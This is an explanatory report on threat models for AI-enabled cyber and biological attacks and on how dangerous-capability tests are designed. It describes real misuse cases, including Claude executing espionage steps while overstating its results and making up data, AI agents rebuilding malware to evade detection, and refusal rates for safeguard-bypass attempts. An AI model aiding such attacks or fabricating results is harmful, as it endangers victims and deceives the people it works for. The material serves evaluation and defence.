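These percentages measure effort rather than importance. People did a small part of the work, but the campaign could not have happened without their targets and their framework. The human share may also have been larger than estimated, because Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude. It would have missed most of the time people spent building the framework or planning elsewhere. There is also evidence that the group handed its access to other teams after the initial intrusions, and Anthropic would not have seen all of those teams'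 work.

The group relied mostly on open-source programs that security professionals use to test defences, such as network scanners and password crackers. Its own development work went mainly into the framework that connected Claude to them. In Teece's terms, the programs were generic assets, which anyone could obtain, and the framework was a specialised one. The framework did not stay specialised for long, since publicly available agent frameworks now reproduce much of its structure, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

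Claude also made errors that slowed the attackers. It frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check all its results, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An evaluator modelling this attack in late 2025 would have had to treat people who could recognise false results as a resource the attacker needed.

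The campaign also exposed a weakness in threat models that only list techniques. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, used ATT&CK to classify the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The median attacker used Claude for 16 techniques. The espionage group used it for 30, and dozens of attackers whom the researchers rated as medium risk each used it for about as many. The group stood out for how it had Claude link the techniques and decide what to do next, which ATT&CK has no entry for. Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how ATT&CK might cover it.

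Most of the other attackers used the model for preparation. Among the 832 accounts, 69% used it to develop tools, mainly malware, and only 6.5% used it for lateral movement. This fits the Google DeepMind survey, in which preparing the attack was the most common bottleneck. Many of these attackers may never have got inside a network, or may have used other software once they did, so the low figure for lateral movement doesn't show that models were of little use there. In the second half of the year, the recorded activities shifted from tool development toward work that implies access to a network, such as looking up its user accounts.

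### A low-skilled attacker with 600 firewalls

The espionage group had plenty of resources. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a much weaker attacker, a Russian-speaking individual or small group with low to medium technical skill, probably after money. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, this attacker gained access to more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. The case is known in unusual detail because the attacker left plans, tools and victims' data on a publicly accessible server.

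The attacker supplied the servers, access to at least two commercial AI services, and the ability to run standard hacking tools. The models provided most of the rest, including a large collection of programs, step-by-step plans, commands and help with reports. Based on the amount and variety of the software alone, AWS would have expected it to come from a well-resourced development team.

The victims' mistakes contributed a lot. They had left their firewalls' management pages open to the internet behind weak passwords, with no second form of authentication. AWS saw no sign that the attacker had exploited any flaw in the firewalls themselves. From the firewalls, the attacker got into several organisations' internal networks and stole complete databases of login details. The attacker also targeted backup systems, which criminals often do before deploying ransomware.

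The attacker mostly failed against better defences. The attacker's notes list services that the owners had already patched and flaws that didn't apply to the target's software. When a plan from the model didn't match what was on the network, the attacker could not fix a failed exploit or think of another way in, and moved on to an easier victim. The models let this attacker operate at scale, the third of Gekker and colleagues' kinds of critical capability, but didn't remove the bottleneck of adapting to a well-defended network.

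Evaluators would have missed that bottleneck in a sandbox with no defenders. If they had tested only on a well-defended network, they would have missed the danger too, because this attacker could do serious damage without getting past strong defenses.

### Attacks that need fewer people

Later attacks relied less on people. Anthropic's 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber cases, the AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

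One of the attackers was an espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia. Its AI agents checked whether security products had begun to detect its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. Previously, someone had to write a replacement each time defenders learned to detect a tool. That work slowed even capable groups, and automation greatly reduced it. People in the group mainly refined the automated workflows when needed.

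The report also describes criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion collective. One of them extracted login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In several intrusions the criminals stole the victim's keys to paid AI services, and one attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An attacker's own budget is therefore an imperfect guide to how much computing it can use.

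The cases only partly support Anthropic's conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Anthropic describes several of the opportunistic criminals in its cases as advanced, and the unsophisticated attacker in Amazon's case succeeded only against weak defences.

Even when a model finds a flaw, the attacker may need something else to use it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports the first zero-day exploit that the group believes an attacker developed with AI. Criminals had planned to use it on a large scale. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, on a popular administration tool, but it worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password. A threat model that considered only the AI's ability to find unknown flaws would have left out the stolen passwords the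 plan depended on.

In late April 2026, an executive at Google's threat intelligence group said that fully automated attacks on a mass scale were not yet common (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). By November, the group had found what it believes is the first attack that AI ran from beginning to end without human involvement. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system of several agents that compared widely used software before and after each security update, inferred what the update had fixed, and then wrote and ran an exploit. Data on the attackers' server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites.

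Before the intrusion began, people still had to build or assemble the system, run a server and supply keys for the AI services. Most of this work only had to be done once, and the attackers could reuse the setup against many victims. In the 2025 espionage campaign, by contrast, someone had to approve each important step.

Neither the firewall campaign nor the automated attack fits neatly into Google DeepMind's seven patterns. The basket has no separate pattern for trying weak passwords on hundreds of devices, or for exploiting a software flaw in the days after the vendor fixes it. Both kinds of attack are older than language models, but they take much less work with AI. Any fixed basket has this problem, because the amount of work an attack takes affects whether it is worth attempting.

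Models also still make mistakes. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two serious flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most of them didn't work and that AI had probably written many of them. How much such mistakes hinder an attacker depends on the threat model. An attacker whose system tries exploits automatically can tolerate a high failure rate, but a spy who must stay unnoticed can't.

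### The limits of incident data

Records of real attacks fill in some of what sandbox tests leave out, but they also have large gaps. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 attacks reported between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which someone has stated or credibly suspected the use of AI. It has 27 entries for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 so far. The compilers caution that these counts cover only attacks that someone noticed and publicly reported. Part of the increase may therefore come from companies looking harder.

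The compilers consider AI use confirmed in 146 incidents. In another 110, a credible investigator inferred it from traces such as the style of the code, and in the remaining 33 the evidence is weak. Only 57 incidents have reports from two or more independent publishers. Independent confirmation would be valuable because many of the companies that publish these reports also sell AI models or security products.

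Skilled attackers who use AI discreetly are probably underrepresented in the record, because careless attackers are much easier to catch. Amazon learned so much about the firewall campaign because the attacker was careless. Google inferred that criminals had used AI for the zero-day exploit partly from textbook-style formatting and a made-up severity score, which a more careful programmer would have removed. AI agents can also be conspicuous. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, found that the agents in the campaigns they tracked used standard tools and left distinct traces.

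AI companies see only what happens on their own services. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private computers leaves no record with any provider. The system that Google described in November used locally hosted models alongside commercial ones. Selection also affects which of the visible activity gets studied. Guru and colleagues included only accounts for which they had enough detail to identify the techniques. They found that the share of attackers at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

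Incidents also lack a comparison group. Nobody knows how many firewalls the attacker in Amazon's case would have reached without AI, and criminals were trying weak passwords on a large scale long before language models existed. Amazon's judgement that the campaign would once have required a larger and more skilled team is plausible, but it is an expert's estimate, not a measurement of uplift.

The delay before publication varies a good deal. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* (2026), Amazon published its findings on 20 February 2026, two days after the last activity it had observed. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in September 2025 and disclosed it in November. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) dates the company's next major collection to 10 September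 2026. That collection included operations Anthropic had disrupted as early as the previous December. Investigators may need this time to warn victims and work with the authorities, but AI capabilities can change considerably in eight months.

The models in the record are often less advanced than the ones evaluators are testing. Apart from one case of illicit copying, none of the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved the company's strongest classes of model, Fable and Mythos. Outside attackers have also normally had no chance to use a new model that a developer is testing before release. Evaluators can use the record to learn how attackers work, what they already have and where earlier models failed to help them, but they need to test the new model to find out whether it would get attackers past those points.

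## Building a threat model for biological attacks

A threat model for biological attacks has to record the attacker's physical resources and practical skill as well as their knowledge, because the attacker has to obtain materials, work in a laboratory and deliver the weapon to its target. By contrast, someone breaking into a network can do nearly all the work at a keyboard and can rerun a failed program within seconds.

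Public threat models of this kind are fairly new. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) pointed out that information is only part of what an attack requires, and that no harm can happen until someone physically makes, tests and releases a biological agent. At the time, researchers had no detailed account of how better access to information would raise the risk across the whole process.

### The stages of an attack

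In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) divide a biological attack into six stages, each with a main type of barrier. They started from a five-stage process that OpenAI had used and compared it with the stages used by two biosecurity organisations.

| Stage | What the attacker has to do | Main barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Choose an approach and plan the attack | Information |
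| Acquisition | Obtain the materials | Physical access and suppliers' checks |
| Enhancement | Make the agent more dangerous | Tacit knowledge |
| Formulation | Turn the agent into a usable weapon | Tacit knowledge |
| Delivery | Get the weapon to its target | Physical and operational |
| Evasion | Avoid checks, detection and identification | Institutional |

Information is the main barrier at only one of the six stages. The order of the stages is approximate, since an attacker would have to get past suppliers' checks long before the end.

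Other public versions divide the process differently. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) uses seven steps, starting with the intention to attack and ending with release. It judges that access to ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins, could make four of them easier, though it calls this subjective. Including intention at least gives evaluators a place to record motivational barriers.

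Anterola and colleagues express the chance that an attacker completes every stage as a product:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the probability that a particular type of attacker completes one stage, given that it has completed all the earlier ones. If an AI model doubles the probability at the planning stage, it doubles the probability of the whole attack. But while the physical stages remain hard, the doubled probability is still very small, so help with planning may make little practical difference.

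Acquisition and delivery need a different formula, because an attacker may have several routes to choose from. The probability of completing such a stage is the probability that at least one route works:

p(stage) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

Each p refers to one route. An evaluator who considers only one route will underestimate how likely the attack is. However, the formula assumes that the routes fail independently and that the attacker can try them all. A group with little money may get only one attempt, and a lack of practical skill could make it fail on every route.

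Anterola and colleagues don't put numbers into these formulas for biological attacks because they consider the public evidence too thin. Estimates for cyber attacks can draw on records of break-ins and results from cyber ranges. In biology, there have been effectively no successful sophisticated attacks in modern times, so experts have to judge how a hypothetical attacker would do at each stage, and nobody can check their answers against real attacks. Governments may know more. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), key evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks is confidential, and the law or safety rules often prohibit the tests that would resolve the uncertainty.

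### Materials, laboratories and time

Many of the complementary assets in the cyber cases, such as free hacking programs and stolen access to computing, were easy to get. Attackers can't copy biological materials or a laboratory the way they copy software. Suppliers of the materials may check who is ordering, and a laboratory requires space, equipment and people who know how to use it.

Mistakes also set back a biological attacker more than a hacker. A hacker whose exploit fails usually still has the exploit, whereas a failed experiment can use up materials and weeks of work. Even the American and Soviet weapons programmes sometimes had contamination problems they could not solve, and some of their agents failed at intermediate stages of development.

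Secrecy adds to the delay. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, cites Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo as cases in which the mere prospect of an inspection or police activity could make a programme stop work, move its equipment or destroy some of its stock. Export controls also cause delays, because a covert programme may have to combine poorly matched equipment from several sources. A written test doesn't include either source of delay.

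The physical barriers may weaken. Anterola and colleagues point to AI systems that design biological molecules, laboratories that run with little human labour, and a system that connects AI agents to smart glasses and robots to assist people during experiments. None of this work demonstrated a complete route to a weapon. Anterola and colleagues conclude that evaluators may rely on the physical barriers for now but should keep checking them. Estimates of what attackers can do without their own laboratory could become outdated if automated laboratories start accepting work from outsiders with few checks.

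### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Experts also disagree about how much practical skill an attacker needs, which strongly affects the probabilities they would give for the middle stages. Some consider hands-on skill and good organisation the main barrier to biological weapons. Others think this barrier is overestimated and that AI models can already explain much of what an attacker needs to know.

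Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, is a leading proponent of the first view. Her best evidence comes from two Soviet weapons that one institute designed and other facilities had to produce. The production staff received samples and extensive written instructions but could not make the weapons until the designers came to help in person. At one site, in Kazakhstan, the staff needed five years to achieve production. A visiting team filled the gaps in their knowledge, but adapting the process to the site's equipment, people and local conditions took three more years of experiments. The resulting weapon differed from the original.

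She explains such failures by distinguishing several kinds of tacit knowledge. An individual builds personal skill over years of practice and may be unaware of some of it. A team has knowledge that no single member fully possesses, and this knowledge tends to disappear when the team breaks up. An organisation has habits that help or hinder learning. Covert programmes are at a disadvantage because most start with little relevant expertise and then organise themselves to avoid detection, which makes it harder for their members to learn from one another.

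The Soviet case is strong evidence that documents alone may not be enough, even for a state facility with professional staff, but it is weaker evidence about a small group today. The Soviet programme was trying to move production between facilities, and a group with a more modest aim might avoid some of those difficulties. The production staff also had no adviser they could question at any hour, a role an AI model can partly fill.

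Brent and McKelvey (2025) make the opposing case in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND. They start with a Norwegian extremist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training and relied heavily on information from the internet, yet he obtained the materials, carried out difficult chemistry and corrected his own mistakes. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses.

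They also argue that what people call tacit knowledge can be divided into separate capabilities, many of which can be put into words. To support this, they reviewed past efforts to document laboratory work with viruses, then questioned three 2024 AI models (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about a demanding virology task. They judged that all three gave accurate instructions and guidance, and conclude that safety assessments should stop treating tacit knowledge as a dependable barrier.

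Their evidence has gaps too. The extremist worked with chemicals, which don't have to be kept alive, and one success doesn't show how many similar attempts failed. His case suggests that a determined novice can learn more than experts might expect, but he succeeded without a language model, so it doesn't show how much one would add. The conversations with the three models also didn't test whether a novice could follow the advice in a laboratory.

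Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes two objections to this kind of argument. First, a novice may be unable to tell when an AI model's advice is wrong, and experiments have found critical errors in such advice. Second, even perfect instructions don't give the reader manual skill or the judgement to adapt a procedure to a different laboratory. She thinks analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly when they count only what people can put into words.

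Brent and McKelvey in effect answer the historical evidence by arguing that persistence can replace much formal training. The extremist had to choose among alternatives and solve unexpected problems, which takes the sort of judgement that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says instructions can't provide. An AI model that helps with troubleshooting could speed up this kind of self-teaching.

Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "tacit knowledge" means. If it means only knowledge that nobody can put into words, an AI model can't supply it in writing, but fewer skills may count as tacit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it more loosely, as practical expertise that people usually gain only through laboratory experience, and says that AI models can provide some kinds of it. Evaluators who don't define the term may appear to disagree about the facts when they mean different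 things by it.

The rest of the disagreement is about what people can do in practice. Brent and McKelvey make a good case that AI models can explain much of what used to require an experienced colleague, but they don't show that a beginner could act on the explanations. The laboratory trial found no significant effect from mid-2025 models, which fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view better, though it doesn't rule out a larger effect from newer models. Smart glasses could also weaken her argument that skill passes between people working side by side, because they could let an AI agent watch someone work and correct them on the spot.

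George Mason University (2024) summarised her view that new technologies, including AI, don't remove the knowledge barrier because they require new expertise of their own. That view already needs qualifying. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on choosing and operating specialised biological software. The agents could manage the first steps, which might reduce the expertise a person needs to use it. But this applies only to work on a computer, and a person who gets a design from the software still has to make it.

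Evaluators can build a threat model without settling the dispute, but they should state how much practical skill they assume the attacker has and how much of that skill they think an AI model can replace. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley suggests asking which stage a technology makes easier, whether the benefit extends to later stages, and what new complications it brings or expertise it requires. These questions are useful even to someone who expects AI to help attackers a great deal.

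### What evaluators assume about resources

Public guidance describes the attacker's education in more detail than their laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an industry consensus on a central case in which an AI model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological weapon. The Forum warns that information alone may not help such people overcome practical obstacles, such as getting access to a laboratory or dangerous materials. It therefore treats crossing this threshold mainly as a reason for further assessment or stronger safeguards.

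The Forum recommends testing for particular bottlenecks. Evaluators should ask whether the AI model does significantly better than other available resources at:

- producing or judging ideas for an attack
- helping to obtain materials and equipment
- helping with design and formulation
- helping with release
- carrying out biological research on its own

Evaluators should also consider the whole supply chain, including protections unrelated to AI. But the Forum doesn't specify a budget, a time period or a level of laboratory access.

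The company thresholds that the Forum collected in May 2025 also leave much of this unspecified. Anthropic, which has since rewritten its policy, was the most explicit. It assumed attackers with a basic science background, funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. A year is short compared with the five years that production took at the Soviet site, though it may sound generous for a test. Google DeepMind referred to a "low-resourced actor", while Amazon described someone who was not an expert in the subject and mentioned neither money nor time.

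The companies also chose different baselines for the information an attacker already has. OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic used online resources from 2023. A fixed year keeps the baseline from shifting as other AI models improve. With a shifting baseline, each new model might seem to add little even while attackers' total abilities grew. The Forum notes that a fixed year may become unsuitable as the wider risk changes. By late 2026, a comparison with 2021 can show how much AI as a whole has added, but it gives little information about what one more model adds to those already available.

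The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) broadens the Forum's view of attackers by asking developers to consider AI agents together with specialised biological tools, since the combination may do things that neither can do alone. It distinguishes the danger that AI may let more people use existing biological capabilities from the danger that it may let experts create something worse than they could before. The Forum wants evaluators to test whether agents can use tools and carry out work over many steps, and to consider how mature each biological tool is. In effect, evaluators should assume that an attacker may have specialised software. The guidance notes that laboratories accessible over the internet could further reduce practical barriers, but it again leaves evaluators to decide the attacker's budget and facilities.

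Some papers state their assumptions about the attacker more directly. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for comparing the dangerous capabilities of AI models. In its chemical and biological tests, the attacker has general scientific literacy and access to a commercial AI model, but no specialist knowledge or laboratory resources. The framework excludes physical work, which fits an attacker who could not do any. These stated assumptions make it clear that the results don't describe a funded group with its own scientists. The paper leaves other details open, including how much money and time the attacker has and whether they work alone.

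The test also gives this attacker prompts that draw on question sets written by experts. Knowing what to ask is a form of expertise that a real novice might lack. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply to a non-expert with structured help. A person with the same education and no such help might get much less from the same AI model.

### What written benchmarks can show

Most public biology tests are sets of written questions. They measure what the AI model knows and how well it solves problems on paper, so they mainly cover ideation and part of enhancement. Anterola and colleagues find that there are no agreed AI tests for formulation and delivery, the stages with the greatest potential consequences. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley likewise says that threat assessments concentrate on designing an agent and neglect everything needed to turn it into a weapon.

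For an attacker without a laboratory, a model's high score on a biology benchmark mainly shows that lack of information may no longer be the biggest obstacle. It is poor evidence that the attacker could complete an attack. The model may not even add to what the attacker could learn without it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that strong benchmark results leave it unclear whether novices do better with an AI model than with the internet alone, since they have to ask useful questions and understand the answers.

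*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a widely used set of questions about hazardous knowledge, defends testing knowledge even if equipment and materials are the real bottleneck. It argues that automation and outsourcing may weaken the physical bottlenecks, that some kinds of knowledge help people get around them, and that knowledge of more dangerous threats could increase the expected damage even if the bottlenecks remain. These are good reasons to run the benchmark, but they don't justify assuming that an attacker has the equipment when a model scores high.

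The same score can be more worrying if the attacker has a laboratory and trained staff and lacks only the answer to a difficult technical problem. On VCT, the virology benchmark, the best AI models score about 52% and trained virologists about 22%, so even a qualified team may have gaps in its knowledge that a model could fill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to make up for knowledge they lack.

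A group with a laboratory can also cope better with an AI's wrong answers. CSIS describes researchers who used AI to generate thousands of designs for viruses that infect only bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. Expert staff and extensive laboratory testing made those successes possible despite the many failures. Someone without a laboratory could not have told which designs were any good.

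Benchmarks can still mislead evaluators about capable groups. If a group's staff already know the answers, a model's high score doesn't show that it would help them, and questions about single experiments don't measure whether it could help them keep a large project working. Brent and McKelvey, in the first version of their paper, criticised benchmarks for overlooking the help AI can give to skilled people as well as novices. The research organisation SecureBio assessed an AI model before its release using question-and-answer tests that included practical troubleshooting. It concluded that AI models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern, despite the models' blind spots on sensitive topics.

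Older questions are becoming less useful for assessing the risk from either kind of attacker. In 2025, Epoch AI found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* that scores on the publicly described benchmarks had rapidly approached their limits, including those designed to test practical laboratory skill. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks no longer reveal much about new AI models, but that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think matter most for real risks. Averaging scores across all questions could hide those gains.

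Difficult questions are the most likely to have answers that a trained team doesn't already know. If the threat model includes such a team, evaluators should report the results on these questions separately and not dismiss them because a novice would have no laboratory to use the answers in.

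## Choosing which attacker resources to put inside a cyber test

Evaluators have to turn their threat model for cyber attacks into settings for a test. They decide how much computing power the AI model gets, which programs it can run, where in the network it starts and whether it can reach the internet. They also decide whether the developer's safeguards stay on, whether people can help the model, and whether anyone defends the target. Each decision adds or removes something a particular kind of attacker would have, so two teams can test the same model on the same network and get very different results.

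| Choice | Setting that usually raises the score | Attacker this setting represents |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Large | Someone with money for computing, or with stolen access to it |
| Software tools | Standard hacking programs supplied | Anyone who can download and run them |
| Starting position | Inside the network | An insider, or an outsider with a stolen password |
| Internet access | Open | Almost any real attacker |
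| Developer's safeguards | Off | Someone who has got around them, or who runs a model without them |
| Human help | Skilled people can step in | A group with its own specialists |
| Defenders | Absent | Someone attacking a victim that doesn't watch its network |

A setting that raises the score exaggerates the danger only if the attacker would lack the resource it provides. Starting a test inside the network is realistic for a disgruntled employee, but it overstates the threat from an outsider who can't get in. The settings should also all fit the same attacker. A tiny token budget suits someone with no money, while skilled human help suits an organised group, so a test that combines them may not represent any attacker the evaluators are worried about.

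### Computing and tools

The AI Security Institute uses different token budgets for different tests. For the capture-the-flag results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, most models could use 2.5 million tokens on each easier task and 50 million on each task meant for practitioners and experts. The limit on the institute's cyber ranges was 100 million tokens.

A small token budget can make a model look incapable of something it can do. The AI Security Institute estimates that six of its short-suite tasks would each take a human expert at least eight hours. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt but was less reliable on the sixth. When the institute removed the cap, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too.

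Recent models benefit more from extra tokens than older ones, so a fixed token cap hides more of their ability. This can distort the apparent speed of progress as well as individual models' scores. In a separate study, the AI Security Institute confirmed that raising the caps changed how fast the most advanced models seemed to be improving.

Attackers can also use computing power to make a model better at the attack. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues at Princeton University raised an agent's score on a set of capture-the-flag challenges by more than 40% relative to its starting point. They used the equivalent of eight hours on a single Nvidia H100, an AI chip, and gave the agent no outside help. They conclude that evaluators should ask how much an attacker with a given amount of computing power could improve an agent, rather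 than treat the agent as fixed.

Renting one such chip for eight hours costs far less than $1,000, the most that RAND's amateur attacker can spend, so the cost would stop almost nobody. The attacker would still need to know how to use the computing power. The gain might also be smaller in a real attack than in a capture-the-flag challenge, where it is obvious when the agent has succeeded and nobody reacts when it fails.

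Hacking programs are easier to provide than computing power. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that for The Last Ones, the institute's 32-step range, the institute gave models the programs in Kali Linux, a free operating system for security testing, and some more specialised software. This is a sensible minimum, because a test without such programs would represent an attacker who can use an advanced AI model but can't download free software. Both the espionage group and the much weaker attacker in Amazon's firewall case used standard tools.

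The scaffold is harder to choose. The institute used a simple one in which the model alternates between reasoning and running commands. When a run became very long, software condensed the earlier parts so the model could keep working. Many attackers could set up something similar, so this scaffold is a reasonable match for them, but a poor one for the 2025 espionage group, which built its own framework.

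Supplying tools may matter less as models improve. On the institute's hardest range, OpenAI's newest models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute had not seen models do this in its ranges before. Evaluators who represent a poorly equipped attacker by leaving out a tool can no longer assume that the model will lack it.

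### Starting position, safeguards and people

The Last Ones starts inside the network, which suits an insider, a criminal with a stolen password, or the attacker in Amazon's firewall case. An attacker who is still outside must first get in, and the score doesn't measure that step, even though failing at it could stop the whole attack.

If every test started outside the network, a model that couldn't get in would fail at once, and the evaluators would learn nothing about what it could do inside. They can avoid this by testing entry separately. If the threat model includes both insiders and outsiders, this gives them a relevant result for each.

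Developers' safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests and adding classifiers, which detect and block misuse. The institute has permission to test models with the cyber classifiers switched off so that it can measure the most a model can do. Ordinary customers don't get this version, so the setting is more relevant to an attacker who finds a way around the safeguards, steals the model or uses an open-weight model without such classifiers.

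Testing a closed model without safeguards also gives some warning of what will become widely available. The AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. If that gap persists, anyone could download a model with roughly the same cyber capabilities as the tested model within a year.

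A test with the safeguards on measures how much help an attacker could get from the product the company sells. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't mean that 91.5% of attackers would fail, because someone might rephrase a refused request or need only a few answers. The refusal rate also doesn't account for the protection OpenAI adds by monitoring accounts and applying stricter limits to those it considers risky.

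Evaluators need both kinds of test. A weak model with poor safeguards and a powerful model with good ones may give an attacker similar amounts of help today, but the powerful model would pose a much greater risk if someone bypassed its safeguards.

The model works alone on the institute's ranges, as it would for someone who gives an agent a goal and leaves it to carry out the attack. This setup probably understates what the same model could do for a skilled group, such as the one behind the 2025 espionage campaign. Members of such a group could notice false results, suggest another approach or complete a step themselves.

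An evaluator can represent some of this help without putting a person in the test. Zhang suggests giving the model hints for steps that the attacker could already manage. Hints are cheaper than hiring experts and make runs easier to compare, but they work only for problems that the evaluator anticipated, while a human specialist can also deal with unexpected ones.

### Defenders

A "defended" network may have security controls, such as limits on what each user can reach, and software that detects suspicious activity. It may also have staff who investigate alarms and remove intruders. Evaluators who include only the controls are representing a company where nobody responds to alarms.

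Repeated attempts help an attacker less when staff respond to alarms. If a model completes an attack in three out of ten runs, an attacker who can keep trying will probably succeed before long. On a monitored network, though, the first failed attempt may alert someone who removes the attacker's access before a second attempt. A success rate from separate, undefended runs therefore can't show how often the model would succeed against a company that learns from each attempt.

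The AI Security Institute said in April 2026 that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart. It planned to add active monitoring, real-time incident response, and software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack. Evaluators who add defences must also choose what resources the victim has. A test modelled on a hospital with two IT staff needs different defenders from one modelled on a bank with a round-the-clock security team.

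### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The institute's three best-known ranges show how these choices affect what a result means. The models worked without human help on all three.

| Range | Model | Attempts that completed the range |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None; average of 16 of 32 steps |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10; average of 22 of 32 steps |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
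| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In The Last Ones, the model has to steal sensitive data from a protected database inside a company's network. To do this, it has to map the network, exploit flaws, steal login details and move from machine to machine. The attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, which let evaluators give credit for partial progress.

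The value of partial progress depends on the attacker. A novice whose model stops after 22 steps has no stolen data and may not know how to continue. An experienced criminal might finish the attack, with many hours of work already done for them. The steps also aren't equally difficult, so an average of 22 out of 32 doesn't mean the model has done about two-thirds of the expert's estimated 20 hours of work.

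The two Mythos Preview results come from different checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its development. The AI Security Institute received the later checkpoint after publishing its first results. With only ten attempts each, some of the difference between 3 and 6 successes could be luck, but the later checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which makes a real improvement more likely. The institute warns that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates, so a result applies to the version evaluators tested, not to every version sold under the same name.

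Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. The first model checkpoint didn't complete the test because it got stuck in the ordinary IT systems that come earlier in the attack. The institute didn't conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the test had hardly measured that ability.

A group skilled at network intrusion but with no knowledge of industrial equipment could have got past the part where the model was stuck. Evaluators could represent this group by starting the model beyond the IT systems or helping it through them. They should leave the range as it is if they want to represent a novice working alone. The first result was informative about the novice but left the risk from the more capable group almost unmeasured.

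### Zero Energy

Designers of the earlier ranges planted a weak path for the models to find. This is a reasonable way to make sure a test can be solved, but it helps the attacker, since a real company doesn't deliberately leave a route to its most important systems. Zero Energy, whose results the institute published on 1 December 2026, has no planted route and follows many recommended practices for defending a network.

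The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range. It worked with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's authority on cyber security, reviewed the design. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said he and his colleagues had expected the range to last much longer. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed the range in a median of 15.4 hours, with its quickest run taking 5 hours 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours.

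The institute disabled the safeguards and left out a security team. A setup error made the attack easier still by giving GPT-6.2 Astra a foothold inside the network. Thesis9 concludes that the result shows a big jump in ability but doesn't show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company.

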